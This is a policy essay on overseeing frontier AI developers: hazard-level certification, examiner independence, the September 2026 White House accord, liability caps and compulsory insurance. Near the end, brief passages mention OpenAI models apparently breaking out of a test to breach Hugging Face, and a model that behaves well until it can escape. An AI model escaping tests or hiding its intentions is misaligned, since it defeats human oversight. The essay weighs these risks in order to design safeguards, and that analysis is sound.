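A certificate can cover the safeguards around a model, so that no one has to predict how the model will behave. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, takes this approach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched each model's level.

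The proposal draws on two existing systems, the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The department sorts its nuclear facilities into three categories, according to whether an accident could seriously affect people beyond the site, elsewhere on the site or only nearby. It starts with the quantity of each radioactive material in the building. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola, which researchers handle in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. An inspector of a level 4 laboratory checks the air pressure, the filters and the doors, and doesn't need to estimate the probability of an outbreak.

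AI safeguards can be inspected in the same way. Examiners can check who has access to a model's weights, whether a test machine can reach the internet, and how often hired attackers get past the filters. Deciding which level a model belongs to is harder. An official can look up a virus in a list or weigh plutonium, but has to infer a model's hazard from the imperfect tests that certification was supposed to avoid.

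In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI safety levels modelled on biosafety levels. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the third level's protections because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, although it had not established that it was. A law could adopt this sensible default by assigning each new model to the higher level until the developer shows that a lower one is enough. Developers would then have a reason to run good tests, and uncertainty would lead to stronger protections rather than a ban. However, a single overall level would be too crude, because a model may be very good at breaking into computers but useless at biology.

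### Certifying countries instead of models

All these schemes apply only within the country or bloc that adopts them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would set minimum standards for national oversight and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. National regulators would still regulate the companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

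The idea comes largely from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments enforce its standards, including whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots and airlines. It cannot punish a country that does badly, but other governments can. The FAA assesses foreign regulators itself, and when one falls short, that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not open new American routes until September 2023, after the Mexican government had strengthened its aviation agency.

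This arrangement is attractive for AI partly because foreign inspectors would examine the regulator and would not need to enter a developer's laboratory or see its models. This makes it easier for governments to join without exposing trade secrets. The scheme would also exclude military programmes, since it would cover only civilian AI.

An international scheme for certifying national oversight of AI would first need agreement on what counts as good oversight. Aviation's standards have developed since the 1940s, while the EU took until October 2026 to bring its first harmonised AI standard into use. The scheme would also need members whose markets are large enough that exclusion from them would harm other countries. The United States and the EU might be enough to influence most countries, but not China, which has a huge market and many of the leading AI developers outside the United States.

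The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. An aircraft displays its country's registration on the outside and has to land at an airport, where officials can inspect it. But officials inspecting a shipment of furniture can't tell whether the manufacturer used an uncertified model to design it or run the factory. Governments would probably have to begin with AI services sold across borders, because they can identify the suppliers. That would still leave out open-weight models that people download and run at home.

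## Choosing, paying and checking the examiners

A certificate is only as reliable as the examiner who issues it. Examiners need the skill to find problems and the freedom to report them without losing work. In New York, for example, an auditor of hiring tools who wanted repeat business had little reason to complain when a client withheld a bad result.

### Who pays, who picks and who can dismiss

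| Examiner | Example | Who pays | Who picks | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | FDA drug reviewers | Taxpayers, and companies through fees set under law | The agency | The agency; the president can usually remove its head |
| Private firm licensed by government | The EU's notified bodies | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, from an approved list | The manufacturer can switch firms; the government can withdraw the licence |
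| Private firm hired by the developer | Credit-rating agencies | The company under examination | The same company | The same company |
| Industry-funded self-regulatory organisation | FINRA, for American brokers | All member firms, through fees | The organisation | The organisation, under a government agency's supervision |
| Inspectors resident on site | Nuclear plant inspectors | Mostly the plants, through fees | The regulator | The regulator |
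| The company's own staff, acting for the regulator | Boeing engineers | The company | The company, under the regulator's rules | The company |

An examiner's independence depends more on who controls the appointment than on who pays. Operators of American nuclear power plants pay most of the cost of their own inspections, but they cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps at least two inspectors at each site and moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Credit-rating agencies are also paid by the industry they rate, but their customers can switch to a rival.

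### How examiners failed elsewhere

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, some of its employees acted for the regulator, the FAA. The FAA has long delegated checks to industry engineers because it can't employ enough specialists. It used to appoint these engineers itself. Under a scheme that began at Boeing in 2009, the company chose and managed them, so an engineer who objected on the FAA's behalf was obstructing his or her own employer.

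The MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made this software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know. Two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators for a US House committee reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's representatives had known of safety concerns and not told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In response, Congress required the FAA to approve each representative and forbade companies to interfere with their work.

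The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body it had chosen and paid to certify its quality system. For years PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and some 300,000 to 400,000 women received its implants. The auditors announced their visits, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. French health inspectors found it in 2010, when they visited without warning after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

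One patient argued in court that the auditors could have discovered the fraud from PIP's gel invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to inspect devices, read business records or make surprise visits, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. The auditors could therefore do all that was required of them without learning what was in the implants. EU law now requires unannounced audits of device manufacturers at least once every five years.

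Credit-rating agencies had plenty of information but also an incentive to give high grades, because a bank selling mortgage securities could show them to several agencies and pay only the one that offered the best grade. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to securities, but the final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea, and issuers still choose their agencies.

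These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often the same arrangements work. Bond ratings offer a fairer comparison. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it began charging companies too. Its ratings then rose to match. This is good evidence that the payer influences the rating, though it doesn't show which agency's ratings were more accurate.

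### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made several changes:

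- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings, usually called back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly only under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

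The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The effect is modest, but it came from changing the auditors' terms of work without changing the pollution limits or penalties.

Because Duflo and colleagues made the main changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. The arithmetic of back-checks is encouraging, however. If engineers repeat one reading in five, chosen at random, an auditor who invents a single reading has an 80 per cent chance of escaping. An auditor who invents ten has only an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check:

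0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Back-checks should be easier for AI in one respect. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a second team can run the same test on a stored copy of the model. The team would need to repeat the test enough times to allow for randomness in the model's answers.

Other parts of the remedy are harder to copy. Gujarat had a numerical limit on smoke and an accepted way to measure it, whereas two honest AI examiners may disagree about what a test result means. Gujarat also had enough audit firms to assign them at random, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of those specialise in a single danger. Above all, Gujarat's audit reports went to a regulator that could close a plant, and honest reports would probably have changed much less if only the plant's owner had read them.

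### When government should do the testing

Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) looked at nine auditing regimes in other industries for *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* They use a three-step logic based on the severity of the risk, the sensitivity of the information the examiner has to see, and the cost of verifying the developer's claims. The higher these are, the stronger the case for a public body doing the work itself.

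They conclude that government staff should take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could check a company's governance and security, as they already do in other industries, and run tests that only involve prompting a model. Giving private firms all the prompt-only tests seems too broad. An examiner can test whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen without seeing its parameters, but the questions and answers are themselves dangerous.

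Public testing needs staff, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds. The administration has renamed the American testing centre, CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

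Government examiners can lack independence too, because politicians can dismiss or redirect them. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but in November ABC News cited two anonymous former officials who said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

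Reuters' earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months before to help run the centre. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't tell whether either has without published reports.

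A fixed term for the director would help, but less than it once seemed to. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four years before his term ended. A legal duty to publish each finding within a set time, with dangerous details removed, would be harder to evade without anyone noticing.

Even well-protected government inspectors sometimes yield to a company's interests. In 2001 NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down, but the agency let the plant run until the following February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, even though the plant had resident inspectors throughout. The agency's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare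 the owner expense.

Extra inspections do not always help either. Duflo and colleagues also had government inspectors make extra visits to randomly chosen Gujarat plants, and pollution hardly fell. In their 2018 paper, they attribute this mainly to the inspectors' own judgement, because the inspectors had already been visiting the plants they suspected most. AI inspectors likewise need the freedom to investigate what looks suspicious, such as a training run that stopped without explanation.

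### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, who also proposed the AI register, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested a market of private regulators. Under their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*, the government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these firms and follow its rules. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed its targets.

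Private regulators could attract experts whom a government can't afford, and could change their methods faster than legislation can change. But developers would choose their regulators, as banks chose their rating agencies, and regulators may win customers most easily by asking little of them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to detect lax regulators by measuring results. That could work for self-driving cars, but when the risk is that a model might help to start an epidemic, a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records for years.

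Paolo Bova, Alessandra Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) modelled how the government should pay firms that act as regulators. In their model, rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe conduct worked badly, because developers learn how hard the regulators are looking and adjust their behaviour, which leaves the regulators little to gain from better methods. They recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. This requires somebody to check the regulators' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

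Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, rejects the credit-rating model and prefers Underwriters Laboratories, the American company whose UL mark appears on lamps and kettles. The company is worth studying for its long record of finding out how products fail, but manufacturers pay for its tests too. It has stayed strict partly because others rely on the mark and lose money if it is wrong. Fire insurers backed the company in its early years, and it also makes unannounced visits to factories. Copying it for AI would require finding a group with the insurers' interest in accurate results.

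### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokers. It writes rules for them, examines them and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States. The industry would pay, but independent technical experts would sit on the board. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint, reported that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the proposal. It also described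 a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. People familiar with that plan said it would give Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks, a say in the standards. They could not say how the regulator would be funded or which tests it would run.

The SEC is an odd supervisor for this work. Its expertise is in disclosure to investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still privately held in July. Its staff would have to judge whether a private body had properly tested AI systems for biological weapons risks.

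Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think that a body like FINRA could work but that its design leaves five questions unresolved, which they set out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Two of the three have been senior AI officials in the US government.

An AI examining body funded by the industry would have a conflict of interest like that of credit rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers they rate. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, addresses this by having more public members than industry members on its board, but the public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The problem would be worse for AI because there are fewer developers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can withstand pressure from almost any one of them. If six developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply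 17 per cent of its budget. The fees would have to be compulsory so that a developer couldn't threaten to leave after a bad result.

An AI examiner may discover a new way to attack a power grid, and its access to every leading laboratory's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies control the examiner's findings too tightly, it becomes an arm of those agencies. If they are not involved, the country may first learn of a danger from an adversary.

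**Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The public may not trust an examining body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores effects on jobs and privacy.

Developers now decide what outside testers may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Most people who can test these models properly work for private companies.

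**Measurement.** Tests become too easy, results have unreported margins of error, and a certificate describes a system that may since have changed.

One proposal would separate writing safety standards from running tests, and would bar AI companies from funding the standards. Industry money could instead fund shared testing tools. This division is sensible because a developer gains far more from influencing what counts as safe than from influencing the shared software used to measure it.

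FINRA's record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of that half found another job in the industry within a year. An organisation of this kind doesn't drive out every offender, though a government agency might have done no better.

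In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body exercise that power alone. A private AI examiner might face the same limit if it tried to keep a model off the market. It could test the model and recommend a ban, but a government agency would probably have to confirm that decision.

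### What an AI auditor needs to see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, sets out the fullest design for private examiners. It proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only employees use, and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

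The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the developer tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the developer's word and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so the audits available today could miss a fraud like PIP's.

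Depending on the level, auditors might need to study a model's internals, its training, the allocation of computing power and the records of safety decisions, and to interview staff. To protect secrets, the developer could limit the most sensitive material to a few auditors, who would read it at the developer's offices. Anthropic has already given researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, according to Lorica. Such access is useful, but a developer that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it.

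An audit conclusion would lapse automatically when the facts behind it changed, for example after a major update. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm would have to wait before starting. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

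The auditors would answer to a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed despite clean audits. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and in 2023 it found that 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. Still, if accountants with a century of standards fall short this often, new AI auditors will need close supervision too.

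Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and would gain from more demand for audits. The paper's recommendations on independence would restrict those organisations, which makes that part of the paper easier to trust.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.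 The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though the president called it morally binding.

In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

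Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might even assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does omit these points. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly argues that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

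The checklist below draws on failures and remedies in other sectors. Anyone can use it to judge an examiner's independence. The last column applies it to the accord as it stood in early December.

| Question | Why it matters | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner? | Banks shopped for favourable ratings | Each company |
| Who pays? | Ratings rose when issuers began to pay | Each company, with no common pool |
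| Who can dismiss the examiner? | Boeing managed the people who checked its work | The company, unless its contract limits this |
| What qualifications and conflict rules apply? | A firm may end up judging its own advice | None defined |
| Who sets the scope? | TÜV Rheinland could do its job without examining an implant | Each company |
| Can the examiner see records and arrive unannounced? | PIP hid its silicone before visits | Left to each contract |
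| Does anyone repeat a sample of the tests? | Back-checks were part of the remedy in Gujarat | Not among the four layers |
| Who receives bad news? | Gujarat's reports went to a regulator | A committee of the company's own board |
| What follows a bad report? | Plants had a reason to fear honest readings | The company should fix the problem; no legal penalty |

The companies could improve several of these answers before 31 December without waiting for Congress. Each could publish its auditor's contract, promise to publicly explain any dismissal, and let a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. The six companies could also pay into one fund and let an outside body assign the auditors.

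## Liability, compulsory insurance and rewards for compliance

A bad audit report under the September accord carries no legal penalty. Liability can make such a report expensive to ignore, because a firm would rather spend $1 million on prevention than pay $10 million in damages. This works only for harms that a firm can pay for, which excludes the very large harms that people fear most from frontier models.

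### A harm too large to pay for

Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and its new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm in the coming year. A precaution costing $300 million would halve that chance. The expected harm (probability multiplied by size) would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. Society would avoid $500 million of expected harm at a cost of $300 million, so the developer ought to take the precaution.

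But the developer can't lose more than it is worth. By its own calculation, the precaution saves only:

0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million

The company would spend $300 million to save itself $100 million, so it does nothing. Its managers may know the risk exactly and still decide this, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

Now suppose the law makes the developer insure the remaining $80 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss.

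| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $1,000 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer's own expected loss | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Premium for the other $80 billion | $800 million | $400 million | $400 million |

With insurance, the developer saves $500 million in all, the same amount as society, and takes the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. If every developer paid the same premium, the saving would drop back to $100 million. The insured amount also has to be large. The precaution pays for itself only if the developer has to cover at least $60 billion in damages ($300 million ÷ 0.5%), so a law requiring $10 billion of insurance would not change the developer's decision in this example.

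Liability law covers AI harms unevenly, even when the developer could afford to compensate for them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a CSIS report (Allen, 2026), notes that British law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so an injured person usually has to prove negligence. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but Allen quotes a law professor who thinks they keep the limits that made the old rules ineffective.

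Contracts also move the cost of harm away from developers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. An injured stranger has not agreed to those terms, but may find it easier to sue the business that used the model, and that business then recovers little from OpenAI.

### How reactor owners insure one another

In the 1950s, American utilities hesitated to build nuclear reactors because one accident could ruin them and insurers would not offer enough cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and limited their liability for accidents.

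The Act channels the cost to the reactor's operator. Victims may sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance covers the damages whichever company is liable, so victims don't have to find out who made a faulty pump or whether that company can pay. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators also give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability close to strict. The commission has never declared one, even after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

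The money comes in layers. These figures are from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, as of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, under a policy for each site | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million |
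| Beyond the cap | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | Not fixed |

The cap is therefore a little over $16 billion. Owners can pay their share of the second layer in annual instalments, according to the American Nuclear Society. The first layer costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. At that rate, the site's premiums would fund one full payout about every 450 years.

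The system's one big test so far was the Three Mile Island accident. Insurance adjusters quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears any damage above it. Damage from a severe accident could easily exceed $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and decontamination after Fukushima at ¥13.5 trillion, then about $120 billion. The size of the subsidy also depends on how likely such accidents are, and estimates differ more than thirtyfold. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about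 $600,000 in 2008. If experts disagree this much about reactors, which they have studied for decades, any estimate for AI will be very rough.

A cap looks better when compared with what victims would get without the Act. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that bankruptcy already limits liability, so a cap well above a firm's worth, combined with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. That is a fair point about compensation, but it leaves open whether operators take enough care. After an accident, the owner of a single reactor would pay about $158 million into the pool and other owners would pay nearly all the rest, so the owner's main financial reason for caution is the risk of losing its own reactor.

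### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Every reactor owner could have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to watch the others, and Trout describes how they do it. Specialist engineers from the insurance pool inspect plants and share their recommendations. A separate insurer, jointly owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

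Trout cites studies that found the institute very effective. American plants did become safer after 1979, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance. The insurers, the institute and the NRC were all overseeing Davis-Besse while acid was eating through its reactor lid.

Petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into drinking water, provide better evidence. Several American states ran funds that paid for clean-ups and charged every station the same. When Michigan closed its fund, stations had to buy private insurance, which cost more for older and flimsier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, because owners closed or replaced risky tanks early. The insurance in the AI example is supposed to work the same way.

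Insurance can increase risk when insurers don't check what their customers do. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that American no-fault laws, which reduced drivers' liability for accidents, increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed mortgage securities they could not properly assess, which made those securities more popular.

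Insurance against cyberattacks is the closest precedent for AI, and its record is poor. Allen summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover and asked shallow questions about security. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, insurers may have helped fund the attackers.

Fuel tanks and cybersecurity differ mostly in how well insurers can predict losses. An insurer can look up a tank's age and material and knows that old steel tanks leak, but it has no equally good way to tell which companies hackers will breach. AI developers are even harder to assess because nobody yet knows which of their practices best predict a catastrophe.

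### Applying the nuclear model to AI

Trout proposes a version of Price-Anderson for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the involvement of a biological weapon or critical infrastructure. Only the developer of the model would be liable, whether or not it had been careless, and it would have to carry insurance up to a cap.

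Trout expects that a liability cap much above $200 billion or so would make premiums prohibitively expensive and lead developers to scale back their activity rather than take more care. Insurance has to be compulsory partly because developers can't pay damages that exceed their assets. Trout adds that the leading developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium forces them to act on someone else's estimate of it.

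Trout also expects AI insurers to do better than cyber insurers. The risks are so large that insurers would have to pool their money, as they do for nuclear reactors. Without rivals to undercut them, they could afford to pay for safety research and insist on precautions. This is plausible, but a monopoly insurer selling a compulsory product could also raise its prices. Trout suggests regulating premiums or letting developers form a mutual insurer.

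The biggest practical problem with an industry pool is that there are so few developers. Allen reports that a group including insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI sketched a scheme in July 2026 with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If six developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $3.3 billion after an accident that emptied it, about 21 times what the owner of one reactor would owe. Such an accident might also frighten investors away from every AI company just as those companies had to pay.

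An AI accident may also be hard to define. A nuclear meltdown is a single event at a known site, whereas a flaw in a popular AI model might cause small harms to thousands of businesses over several months. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes about what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Such disputes can take years. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued until January 2024 about whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack that cost Merck about $1.4 billion.

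If the developer were solely liable, victims would not have to argue over whether the model or the business using it was at fault, which Lorica considers a serious difficulty. But a hospital that ignored the developer's warnings would then have little financial reason to be careful. A law could address this by letting the developer recover money from a reckless customer after the victims had been paid. Sole liability would nearly ban open-weight models, because the developer would have to pay for any harm strangers caused with altered copies.

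Price-Anderson insurance covers nuclear accidents that result from theft or sabotage. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites nuclear law as a precedent for holding companies liable when they fail to take adequate security measures. For an AI developer, those measures would include protecting its model weights from theft.

Trout doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation. Some AI risks are too large for any insurer, and he wants governments to cover those. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has also called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model, hopes that insurers' scrutiny will push developers to invest in safety.

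### Punitive damages for near misses

No insurance policy can pay for a catastrophe that destroys the insurers and the courts. To address this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a modest harm that came close to being an enormous one, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens, in amounts it can afford.

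The earlier example shows how a court might set the amount. Without insurance, the developer escapes an expected cost of $800 million, which is 1 per cent of the $80 billion it could never pay. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a small accident that does $10 million of damage. The punitive award after a small accident would be:

$800 million ÷ 20% = $4 billion

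A precaution that halved both risks would save the developer an expected $400 million in punitive damages (10% × $4 billion), the same as the reduction in its insurance premium, and no insurer would have to pay $80 billion.

The breach at Hugging Face is the sort of case Weil had in mind. According to Allen, OpenAI's models stole nothing and touched no customer data, so ordinary damages would be small compared with the harm that models able to break out of a test might do. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to strengthen the community's defences, but OpenAI had not agreed as of early September.

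American law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of 145 times the ordinary damages and said that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. The punitive award in the example is 400 times the ordinary damages.

The court would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened, which is no easier for a judge than for an insurer. The method works only if small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes. A developer could avoid most punitive damages by fixing the faults that produce visible accidents, even if a catastrophe would have a different cause, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape.

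Weil also favours strict liability for the most advanced systems and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous abilities. Strict liability is worth having even without the punitive damages, because victims would not need to prove fault in a design process they cannot see.

### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

The insurance market is far from able to provide the cover these plans need. Most ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by accident, which insurers call silent cover. For example, a policy that covers injuries to customers might pay out when a shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice, even though the insurer never considered that risk when it set the premium.

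Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions apply to any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, excluding "any actual or alleged use" of AI in some professional and directors' policies. Allen points out that under this wording a business could lose its cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint.

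More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

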